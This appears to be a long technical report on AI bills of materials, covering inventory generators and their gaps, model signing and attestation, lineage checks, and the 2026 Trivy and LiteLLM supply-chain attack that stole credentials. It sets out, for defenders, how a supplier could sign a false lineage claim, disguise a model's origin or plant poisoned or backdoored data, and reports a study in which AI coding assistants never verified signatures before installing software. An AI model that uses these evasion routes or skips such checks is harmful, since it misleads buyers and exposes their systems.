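Current tools can produce a valid inventory for almost any popular public model, but most of the AI-specific fields are empty. Often the publisher never wrote the information down, and sometimes the tool fails to find it. Even for ordinary software, tools disagree about what a project contains.

### How generators work

Some generators read a model's public page. OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, collects information from the model card, the configuration and other files in the repository, and writes a CycloneDX 1.6 file. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the tool's developers built it before the standards had settled, partly to test their assumptions, and later gave it to OWASP.

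Other generators scan a company's own code. AIBOM, the scanner that also looks for prompts, can read Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and .NET code. Many ordinary SBOM tools can also scan containers, which package a program with the software it needs to run.

A third approach is to record the work as it happens. A generator can copy settings and test results from the log of a training run. *AIBoMGen* (2026), for example, also signs its record during training.

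The retailer would need all three methods to cover its support assistant:

| Method | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | The base model's licence and declared datasets | The adapter, the document store and anything the publisher left out |
| Scanning code and containers | The gateway library, prompts in the code and calls to the hosted model | Where the weights came from, and tools that a remote server adds later |
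| Recording the build | The adapter's training settings and the ticket files used | How the AI developer trained the base model, and changes after the build |

A code scanner could also miss the hosted model if the gateway reads the model's name from a settings file when it starts.

### An audit of 97,940 models

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the OWASP tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models. They started with records of 2,942,466 models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. They didn't fill any gaps by hand.

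| Information | Share of inventories that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Any text in the description field | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The retailer could learn from these inventories which model it had and, in about three-quarters of cases, what licence the publisher had declared. They would rarely help it judge whether the model suited customer support. The description field was almost always filled, but only 211 inventories had more than placeholder text in it. If someone reported a tampered model, the retailer would also need a hash of the weights and the name of the base model, but the fields in the study include neither.

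Inventories listed technical limitations in 49.04% of cases when the model had both a research paper and declared datasets, but in only 7.16% when it had neither.

### What the score measures

The OWASP tool also gives each inventory a score out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and calculates:

$$\text{Score} = P \times \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{f_i}{n_i}W_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of fields filled in category $i$, $n_i$ is the number of fields in that category, and $W_i$ is the points available. $P$ is a penalty factor that reduces the score by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing, and by 20% if four or more are. It reduces the score by 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

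The mean score was 54.31. The last column below is a reconstruction from the average for each category:

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

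A 5% penalty would reduce the total to 54.15, close to the reported mean. The same calculation with the lowest figure in each category gives 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the penalty, which matches the lowest score in the study. Most inventories therefore probably lost 5% for missing important fields.

Much of a score of 54 comes from fields that are easy to fill, so it does not mean that the inventory is about half complete. The required fields, worth 20 points, are only the format's name and version, a serial number and the version of the inventory file. Any working generator can fill these in without information about the model. The scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, a difference of only about 22 points between the worst and best documented models.

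The 269 models that shared the top score included many quantised copies of models such as Llama and Qwen. Many were in the GGUF format, and Liu and Tsai found that people who publish GGUF files rarely record how they made them. The retailer's quantised copy could therefore get the top score even if nobody could reproduce it from the published information.

OWASP describes the score as a measure of how well a model is documented. It doesn't measure whether the documentation is accurate, so a wrong licence earns as many points as a correct one. Erfan and colleagues also warn that a filled field may be vague or outdated, and advise users to check individual fields before relying on an inventory.

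### Missing from the card, or missed by the tool?

Seven of the model-card fields, including those for intended use and test results, were empty in every inventory. But at least some of the almost 98,000 publishers had very likely described what their model was for.

An earlier study gives good reason to blame the tool. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) examined the section headings in the model cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found 587 sections headed "intended uses & limitations" and 343 headed "intended use". Models that popular should easily have passed the later study's 100-download threshold.

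The figures for links to version control, where developers keep the history of their code, also look suspicious. Erfan and colleagues report such a link in about 51% of the inventories for text-generation models and in all 15,349 inventories for other kinds of model. Publishers' habits are unlikely to differ so sharply by type of model, so the tool may have treated the two groups differently.

The OWASP tool can optionally use AI to infer missing metadata and summarise descriptions. Erfan and colleagues don't say whether they turned these options on. The summaries in particular might have changed the result for meaningful descriptions.

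ALOHA, the tool that D'Avino and colleagues built, also turns Hugging Face pages into CycloneDX files. It looks for information under particular headings, which is difficult because few publishers follow the site's template. For example, 1,189 of the 10,000 cards used the heading "usage", while 699 used the template's "uses". D'Avino and colleagues matched the common alternative headings to the template's headings by hand.

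They then tested ALOHA on 312 models, a random sample of the 1,643 that had at least 100 downloads and 100 likes in February 2025. When a field was empty, they read the model card to find out why. Of 1,470 empty fields, about 78% were empty because the card didn't have the information, and another 22% because the information was in a part of the card that ALOHA didn't search. For the remaining 12, the publisher had restricted access to the card.

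Adding the information they found by hand to ALOHA's results gives an estimate of what a better tool could have collected:

| Information | OWASP tool, 97,940 models | ALOHA, 312 models | ALOHA plus information found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Description | 0.2% (meaningful) | 42.9% | 82.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% | 28.2% | 37.8% |
| Intended use | 0% | 24.7% | 35.3% |
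| Test results | 0% | 13.1% | 45.5% |

The two samples aren't directly comparable because ALOHA's models were more popular and so probably better documented. But popularity can't explain the gap in descriptions. If the 312 models were typical, ALOHA would have found descriptions for about 700 of the 1,643, more than three times the 211 meaningful descriptions in the much larger study.

A better tool would help much less with datasets. People who read the model cards found datasets for only 37.8% of the models, so the main problem is that publishers don't name them. The main problem with intended use is also that publishers don't state it, though a better tool would at least raise that figure well above zero.

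D'Avino and colleagues give a full example inventory for a small language model called bitnet_b1_58-3B. It lists the model's name, publisher, MIT licence, task, architecture and software library, and links to its Hugging Face page. The list of datasets is empty, and the inventory gives no version or hash for the model.

Both studies cover only individual public models, so they leave out most of what a company like the retailer runs. Text-generation models make up 84% of the larger sample. Neither study covers inventories that developers wrote for their own models. Developers could produce much more complete inventories than an outside tool, because they have the training records and can hash the original files. IBM, for example, already discloses enough about its training data to fill many of the fields that were empty in these studies.

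### Recording a model's training

Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, tested a tool that uses a company's own records. It combines logs from MLflow, a program for tracking training runs, with information from code and dataset repositories. A language model then writes the fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, and the tool puts the results in an SPDX 3.0 file.

The researchers added MLflow to eight open-source projects and graded the 124 fields that AIGen produced. They rated 59% error-free and 32% good with minor omissions. The other 9% had large gaps or factual errors. Fields copied directly from the logs, such as training settings and test results, were consistently error-free.

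The language model did well when the code or documentation stated the facts clearly, but it sometimes invented details. It also lost context when the tool split long files into sections. Pepe and colleagues used a small model that could run on a company's own computers, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But the project files often didn't mention limitations, and even a current model couldn't reliably report those that nobody had written down.

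An invented limitation could do more harm than an empty field, because a reader would have no reason to look for the real limitation. A company that uses a language model to fill in fields should mark those fields and have someone who knows the system check them.

AIGen's own developers graded its results on eight projects, which isn't enough to show how well it would work in a large company. But the result for logged fields is believable, since copying a number from a log is much easier than finding it in a model card. The retailer could use this method for its adapter, but not for the base model's training settings, because the AI developer has those logs.

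### Ordinary software tools disagree too

No published study appears to have run several AIBOM generators on the same system, so it is unclear how closely their results would match. Researchers have compared ordinary SBOM tools this way and found large differences.

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lock files, which list the exact version of every package the project installs.

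| Tool | Packages found in JavaScript projects | Packages found in Rust projects |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low JavaScript figures mostly reflect a disagreement about what to count. Syft and Trivy are meant to leave out packages that programmers use only to develop or test the software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. But for projects that used a different package manager, it listed both kinds. Trivy left out some development packages but listed their dependencies.

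An inventory can reasonably include or omit development packages. They aren't part of the finished product, but attackers have used them to get into companies' systems. Two inventories of the same product can therefore differ by thousands of entries with no explanation, which is a problem for buyers.

When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories, which a buyer might take to mean that the product had no dependencies. None of the three tools tested filled in the supplier field, even though NTIA had listed it as a minimum element in 2021.

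*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that the inventory tools Trivy and Syft could produce identical, complete inventories when they had suitable lock files. Companies can therefore make their inventories more complete by keeping lock files in a format their tools support.

Python is a harder case, and it is important because so much AI software uses it. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) installed the packages for 200 Python projects and compared them with the lists from four tools. Microsoft's tool did best, finding 66.4% of the installed packages on average, but only 44.4% of the packages it listed were installed.

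A longer list wasn't necessarily more complete. In their wider study of 10,000 projects, Bhuiyan and colleagues found that GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's. Yet in the test against installed packages, GitHub's tool found only 57.3% of the Python packages. The best results for the other two languages they checked were much higher, at 98.4% for Java and 86.7% for JavaScript.

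Many of the Python problems began with the developers. When GitHub's inventories lacked a library's version, the project's requirements file had usually listed the library without one. The retailer could avoid this by specifying an exact version of every package its gateway uses.

Prado and colleagues want the standards to define which dependencies belong in an inventory and to require that each one be labelled with its purpose. A buyer could then filter out the development packages instead of guessing whether the tool had already removed them.

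## How can anyone check that an inventory is true?

An outsider can check fairly easily that a file matches the hash in an inventory, and can often find out who released it. Checking how a model was made is harder, because it takes either a trustworthy witness or enough information to repeat the work. Checking that an inventory leaves nothing out is hardest. The table shows what would be needed to check each claim, using the retailer's models as examples.

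| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | The retailer is still running the quantised copy it downloaded | The file and a reliable record of its original hash |
| A particular party released it | The third party released this copy | A signature, and a reliable way to tell whose it is |
| A particular process made it from particular inputs | The third party quantised the base model and did nothing else | A record from a trusted witness, or enough detail to repeat the process |
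| Nothing is missing | The adapter learned from the listed tickets and no other data | Control over everything that could enter the process, or an independent record to compare |

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that developers put an inventory's claims in signed statements. Each statement includes the words "as attested by identity A", so the signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true. Buyers decide in advance whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. This gives a well-known company a reason to be honest, but someone publishing models under a throwaway account could open another.

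### How model signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers all of a model's files. For the quantised copy, the process would be:

1. The third party's signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
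2. The program signs the manifest with a private key, which only the third party should have. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. If the third party uses the signing service Sigstore, the signature also goes into a public log.
4. Before loading the model, the retailer's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

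The retailer has to specify whose signature the software should accept. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a tampered copy with their own key, and the signature would be valid. If the third party uses an ordinary key, the retailer needs the matching public key from a reliable source.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys, which an attacker could steal. The signer logs in with an account, such as work email, and receives a short-lived certificate. IBM uses this method for its Granite models, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check that the signer was "Granite.Preview@ibm.com".

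According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, these signatures go into a public log called Rekor. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can't quietly change old entries. If an intruder took over the third party's account and signed a tampered copy, the third party could spot the unfamiliar entry and warn users, provided someone was watching the log. But nobody checks that a model is safe, or that its stated lineage is true, before its signature goes into the log.

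A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature wouldn't reveal an earlier change. Users should check the signature after downloading a model and, ideally, again just before loading it, in case someone has altered the files since the download.

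### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also reports that a prototype on Google's Kaggle signs models when people upload them.

Signing a model protects only the users who verify the signature. Anyone else would load an altered model anyway, although CoSAI states that signing means the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model "is completely eliminated".

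NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how much work checking can take. NVIDIA's software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but users have to verify the signature themselves. They have to find the exact version of the model, download it along with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run a command. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same online service as the models. If an attacker took over that service, a user who had saved the certificate earlier would be better protected.

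AI coding assistants now choose and install software for developers, but they don't seem to check the evidence supplied with it. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install six open-source research programs. Some copies came with an SBOM, a signature, an attestation or a list of official channels, and some had signatures or attestations from the wrong issuer. In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any of this evidence only nine times and never ran a command to verify it.

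Shan ran another 216 trials with three more capable models, which didn't verify anything either. The items to be verified were software packages rather than AI models, and newer assistants may behave differently. Still, Shan's recommendation to build the check into the program that runs the assistant makes sense for AI models too. The retailer could set its servers to refuse any model without the expected signature, so that nobody has to remember to check.

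### Records made during training

A signature added after training can't show how the model was trained. *AIBoMGen*, a paper from researchers at Ghent University, has the training platform record the process instead. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model with an approved program and hashes the input and output files.

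The platform then produces a signed CycloneDX inventory and a separate signed attestation, which links the hashes of the inputs to the hashes of the outputs. The attestation uses in-toto, a common format for recording the steps in making software. If the engineer later claimed to have used a different dataset, its hash wouldn't match the one in the attestation. Anyone with the platform's public key can check this.

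The design mainly defends against dishonest model creators. It also uses read-only containers and restricted access to stored files to limit the risks from harmful uploads, stolen accounts and attempts to break out of the isolated container in which training runs. Someone who stole the platform's signing key could still forge records, and the platform can't detect poisoned examples in a correctly formatted dataset.

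The researchers report that the platform reliably detects changes to every type of file it records, but they give no figures for those tests. In their timing tests, producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This added about 3% to the running time of the shortest jobs and 0.2% to that of the longest. These tests varied the length of training rather than the amount of data, and larger files take longer to hash. Even so, hashing a large dataset once should take far less time than training a language model on it.

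A bigger drawback is that the platform can train models only for classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers), using one software library, TensorFlow, so the retailer couldn't use it for its adapter. Letting engineers run their own code would make it more useful, but would also let them interfere with the record. The researchers present the platform as a proof of concept.

### What trusted hardware can prove

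Buyers who rely on AIBoMGen have to trust whoever runs the platform. Other systems require less trust because they use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is inside. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs a statement containing the hash. The program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs to the statement. A buyer can use certificates from the processor's manufacturer to check that a particular program, running on genuine hardware, turned particular data into a particular model.

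In *Laminator* (2024), Duddu, Gunn and Asokan use this method to make model cards that buyers can verify. A model's owner supplies attestations and certificates, which the buyer checks to verify facts about the model. The prototype runs on SGX, Intel's technology for isolating individual programs.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) apply trusted execution environments (TEEs) to every stage from preparing the data to deploying the model. Each step that changes the model has to produce a signed record, so a checker could notice if a step was missing or out of order. They tested a prototype by fine-tuning two models, the older language model BERT and one that ranks search results, both much smaller than today's leading models. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning language models inside Intel's TEEs added less than 10% overhead.

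AICert, from the company Mithril Security, uses a different kind of hardware, a security chip that records which software a computer started with. The Ghent researchers say AICert links the finished weights to the training settings and the hashes of the datasets. It supports only fine-tuning in a fixed software setup and records little about what happens during the training run.

TEEs are most useful when a company trusts the hardware maker more than the firm whose computers it rents. Even with TEEs, Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that the people who run its log and check its records are honest. It doesn't cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The Ghent researchers point out that SGX and TDX, Intel's similar technology for whole virtual machines, have a history of side-channel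 flaws.

The buyer also needs to know what the attested program does. Suppose a training program downloaded extra data but reported only the hashes of the listed files. The hardware could correctly attest that this program had run, and the buyer would discover the problem only by reading the code.

### From one component to the whole system

An attestation usually covers one step, but the retailer needs to know about the whole assistant. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting the steps with signed hashes. The record for the finished system links to the model's weights and the code that runs them, and the record for the weights links to the training data and training code. If someone later swapped a dataset, its hash would no longer match the one on record.

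A program can follow these links to pass on warnings. If researchers found a flaw in a training library, the program could identify every model trained with it and every system containing one of those models. Assurances about a component can't be passed on in the same way. The base model may have passed a safety test, but the retailer runs a quantised copy with an adapter, which could behave differently. Even if the base model was trained without personal data, the assistant wasn't, because its adapter was trained on customers' support tickets.

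Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards for four uses, but they didn't measure anything. Their comparison is also unfair to SPDX, because they say it can't show whether a dataset is used for training or testing, although version 3.0 has a separate relationship for each.

They also overstate what hashes can do about poisoned data. A hash can reveal that someone changed a dataset after its owner signed it, but not that the data was already poisoned. They acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean secure, and they leave for future work how to withdraw an attestation when a component turns out to be compromised.

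In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe software they designed for secure facilities where scientists analyse sensitive data, such as health records. The software records the state of an AI workflow before, during and after it runs, hashes the model and its results, and signs the record.

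The software's format checker found all the errors in 25 test inventories. Radanliev and colleagues used the records to rebuild software environments in four facilities with a 98.7% match, and three of the facilities could restore the original containers exactly. Across 17 workflows, 96.2% of the vulnerabilities the software reported were correct, and it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. Analysts' average time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

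These results suggest that such records can save time and help people repeat a piece of work. But the tests, some of them simulated, didn't include a producer who signed a false statement, so they don't show that the system would catch one. The checker printed in the paper can also miss format errors. It allows any text in the field for a model's type, so it would accept "ai-model", the value in the paper's example inventory, even though CycloneDX doesn't allow it.

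### Repeating the work

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on a witness can try to repeat the process and compare the results. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in a version of Debian, a free operating system, came out identical when people built them twice under deliberately different conditions.

The check can also work for quantised copies. Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight such files after working out the missing settings. In another test, they converted a developer's original weights and got an exact match for the 16-bit file that a third party had used to make its quantised copies. The retailer could therefore sometimes trace a quantised copy back to the developer's own files.

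Some steps are harder to repeat. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration file from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantised copy. Publishers therefore need to share the calibration file itself as well as any description of how they made it.

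When an exact match isn't possible, the retailer could look for differences too large to come from rounding. Liu and Tsai's method for this could miss random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, and to a larger share if it had to allow for more types of computer. It also missed a deliberate edit to the part of the model that represents words.

Checking a random sample takes less work than repeating everything. If $m$ of $N$ parts are false and someone checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false part is about:

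$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

Checking 300 randomly chosen parts has a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false, but only a 0.03% chance if one in a million is. Safronov and colleagues suggest sampling datasets that are too large to sign in full. Sampling would probably reveal widespread changes but miss a few planted examples.

Proof-of-training-data protocols check how a developer trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between, and in what order. A checker picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

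Suppose a developer saved 10,000 copies of a model with 7 billion weights during training. At two bytes per weight, each copy would take up 14 gigabytes, and all of them together would take up 140 terabytes. The checker would also need some of the training program's internal records. Repeating 300 of the training intervals between copies would take about 3% of the original computing power. The retailer could afford that for its adapter, but for one of the largest models, even 3% could cost millions of dollars.

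The developer would also have to show the checker the data for the chosen intervals, which many developers would refuse to do. Because different computers round numbers differently, the checker would have to allow small discrepancies, and a careful cheat might hide changes within them. If the developer used unlisted data in just one of the 10,000 intervals, 300 checks would have only about a 3% chance of finding it.

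### Comparing one model with another

Lineage tests look for signs that one model derives from another, without needing the producer to explain how it made either. The simplest tests compare weights. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a quantised copy's weights can match the original's almost perfectly, while an unrelated model's barely match at all. With a gap that wide, a test could easily expose a supplier who named a completely different base model.

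If a company offers a model only as a hosted service, a tester can't compare its weights with another model's, but can send the same prompts to both and see whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of weights, because two models that share no weights may still give similar answers if they learned from similar data or if one learned from the other's answers.

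Every test needs a threshold for what counts as a match. Lowering it catches more real relatives but also produces more false matches. Suppose a test wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs. If the retailer used it only to compare the quantised copy with its declared base model, a match would be good evidence. But if an investigator compared a suspicious model with 10,000 possible parents, about 100 unrelated models would match. The test would therefore be more useful for checking a declared parent than for finding an undeclared one.

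Someone can also disguise a model by reordering its internal units and changing the connections between them to match. This leaves the model's behaviour the same but can defeat a simple comparison of weights. Extensive further training can hide a relationship between two models too. Even a strong match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both derive from a third.

### A false statement with a valid signature

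Suppose the third party that supplies the assistant's quantised copy secretly trained the base model further on private customer conversations it had no right to use. It then quantised the result and signed a statement that quantisation was its only change to the base model.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory follows the format | Passes | The false statement is in the right field |
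| The files match the signed hashes | Passes | Nobody changed them after signing |
| The third party signed the files and the statement | Passes | It did |
| The signature is in the public log | Passes | The log doesn't show whether the statement is true |
| The base model is genuine | Passes | The third party named a real model |
| The copy's weights resemble the base model's | Probably passes | Further training may change them only slightly |
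| The retailer can rebuild the copy from the base model | Fails | The third party started from different weights |
| A trusted witness recorded the conversion | Missing | The third party did the work on its own computers |

The signature checks all pass because the third party did sign the statement. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantiser can sign its own file as validly as an honest one, and that no signature ties that file to the developer's original weights. Sharif also warns, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, that CycloneDX and SPDX record lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

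Rebuilding the copy is the best test, but it is conclusive only if the third party has supplied the full recipe. Without the recipe, the rebuild might not match even a copy the third party had described honestly, so the third party could blame any difference on its settings.

A closer comparison of the weights might still help, although rounding hides some of the changes. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7. If the extra training moved it to 0.131, it would still be stored as 7, but at 0.128 it would be stored as 6. Across billions of weights, extensive training could change many stored values, but a small edit might go unnoticed.

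A trusted witness to the conversion would have recorded the hash of the file that the third party quantised. The retailer would then have seen that this hash didn't match the base model's and could have asked where the file came from. If the retailer required such a record before using the copy, the third party would have to reveal the extra training or lose the customer.

If the truth came out later, the signed statement could still be useful as evidence of who made the claim. But the retailer could avoid the problem more simply by downloading the base model, checking the developer's signature if there is one, and quantising the model itself. It would then know exactly how the copy was made, although the copy could still contain a backdoor from the base model.

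### Why omissions are harder to find

Checking hashes can detect changes to a listed file, but it can't detect a component missing from the inventory, because there is no entry to check. Suppose the retailer trained its adapter on four files of support tickets but listed only three. All three hashes would match, and the signature on the inventory would be valid.

Files missing from an inventory are easier to find when all the model's files are in one folder. IBM tells users that before they check a Granite signature, they should make sure nobody has added, removed or changed any files. CoSAI suggests that model-sharing sites could reject a model if its folder contains files that aren't in the signed manifest. But a buyer can't find missing datasets or parent models this way, because a model's history isn't stored in a folder.

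A supplier can hide a parent model by leaving the field blank, which doesn't look suspicious because blank fields are so common. In the survey by Jewitt and colleagues, most models had neither a base model nor a dataset listed.

Spoczynski and colleagues list producers who deliberately omit dependencies as a threat to Atlas. A closed platform such as AIBoMGen offers some protection, because all the training data has to pass through it. If the retailer could train its adapter on such a platform, a buyer could be fairly confident that the record included every file used in the run. But the record would identify the starting model only by its hash, so the platform could not detect whether that model had already been trained on a secret dataset.

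Repeating the training has the same limitation. If a checker can reproduce every interval of the run from the listed data, little other data could have been used during it, but the checker still needs to know where the starting weights came from. That would require a complete record for every earlier model, back to one whose training began with random weights.

Buyers can at least make omissions riskier for suppliers. A contract could require the supplier to use CycloneDX's "compositions" field to state whether each part of the inventory is complete. The statement might be false, but the supplier couldn't later claim that it had merely left an optional field blank. A supplier that wasn't sure could mark the gap as a known unknown.

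## Does an inventory help after a component is compromised?

An inventory can help a company find the systems that contain a compromised component, but only if it covers those systems. The March 2026 attack on the LiteLLM library shows how much this coverage matters. An inventory is much less useful for working out what the attackers took, and it can't make stolen passwords and keys safe again.

### The steps of a response

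| Step | What the company needs to know | What an inventory contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the problem | Has anyone reported a bad component? | Nothing until someone publishes a warning to compare it with |
| Find affected systems | Where is the component, and in which version? | The answer, if the list is complete |
| Judge exposure | Did the bad code run, and what could it reach? | The version, but usually not the passwords and keys within reach |
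| Contain | Which machines must we isolate, and which keys must we cancel? | The systems to isolate and the outside services they use |
| Notify | Whom do we need to tell? | The providers of connected services, but not the people whose data leaked |
| Recover | What do we rebuild, and from which clean copies? | The versions and hashes of the last good copies |

Most of the later work depends on finding the component, so a slow search delays it. But a company that finds every copy within minutes could still lose control of its cloud account if it doesn't cancel the stolen keys.

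### How attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway, like the one in the retailer's assistant. The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their builds for security flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), someone stole an access token from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials but left a gap that a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited. On 19 March the group pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on at malicious code. Builds that used any of those labels then ran the attackers' code.

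PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the tampered scanner exposed a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Early evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggested that they uploaded the files directly, bypassing the project's normal release process. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code.

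Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run alongside a program that never used LiteLLM if the library was in the same environment. SOCRadar reports that a bug made the malware start so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and engineers discovered it when they traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

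Many people had LiteLLM only because another package they used depended on it. SOCRadar names five such AI packages, including MLflow and the agent-building framework CrewAI. If one of these packages required LiteLLM without specifying a version, a fresh installation on 24 March could fetch the malicious release. LiteLLM's official container was safe because its developers had fixed the versions of the packages inside it.

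### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM reported that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and many later accounts repeat the figure. But according to PyPI, it received the first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cites a Google investigation that found they were available for more than six hours.

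PyPI's figure for how long the malicious versions were available is more plausible than LiteLLM's 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute, so there would have been only about 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. LiteLLM's timing would also mean that PyPI blocked the releases before anyone reported them.

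The difference matters to anyone searching old build records. LiteLLM advises users to suspect any installation up to 16:00 UTC. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the team had worked with PyPI to delete the packages by then. But LiteLLM's log-searching scripts stop at 12:44 UTC by default. By PyPI's timing, the releases were available until about 13:11, so a user who changed only the date could miss the last 27 minutes.

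### Exposure and confirmed loss

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK published a list, built from about 434,000 files, of more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets the attackers might have. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the 434,000 figure is the number of captured files and data thefts, not of separate build pipelines, as eSecurity Planet describes it. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), another company, Hudson Rock, obtained an archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 company domains.

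An organisation's presence on such a list means that a file probably came from its systems, but doesn't show that anyone used the contents. SOCRadar's table lists 2,242 pipeline runs for Volkswagen but no secrets. The confirmed cases are far fewer. The recruiting company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it, and Checkmarx, a security company, said attackers had used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its code repositories. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, concluded that attackers had also used the Trivy attack to take about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

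SOCRadar's analysis also changed the timeline. Of the 2,188 organisations in its records, 2,085 (95%) had data in the archive dated before 24 March, and so before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed. The earliest record is from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. GitGuardian (2026) attributes the whole archive to the 40 minutes that the malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI, but the dates are strong evidence that most of it came through Trivy.

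For most of these organisations, then, searching for LiteLLM would not have been enough. They also needed to know whether their build machines had run Trivy. A scanner that checks a product during its build isn't part of the finished product, so there is no reason to list it in a normal SBOM.

### The support assistant on 24 March

Suppose the retailer's gateway library is LiteLLM and the assistant runs version 1.82.6, which is clean. At 11:30 UTC on 24 March, an automated test on a build machine installs an agent framework and, as a dependency, LiteLLM 1.82.8. The retailer deletes the build machine as soon as the test ends.

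| Record | What the retailer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inventory of the assistant | It contains LiteLLM 1.82.6, a clean version |
| Build log for 24 March | A test installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 11:30 |
| Build log for 19 March | The build ran the tampered version of Trivy at 19:00 |
| List of credentials on the build machine | Both jobs could read a cloud key, a password for the model store and the key to the refund server |

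The retailer would correctly conclude from the inventory alone that the assistant was clean, but might wrongly conclude that the company was too. Relying on the 40-minute figure would also mislead the retailer, because the test ran 11 minutes after that period ended.

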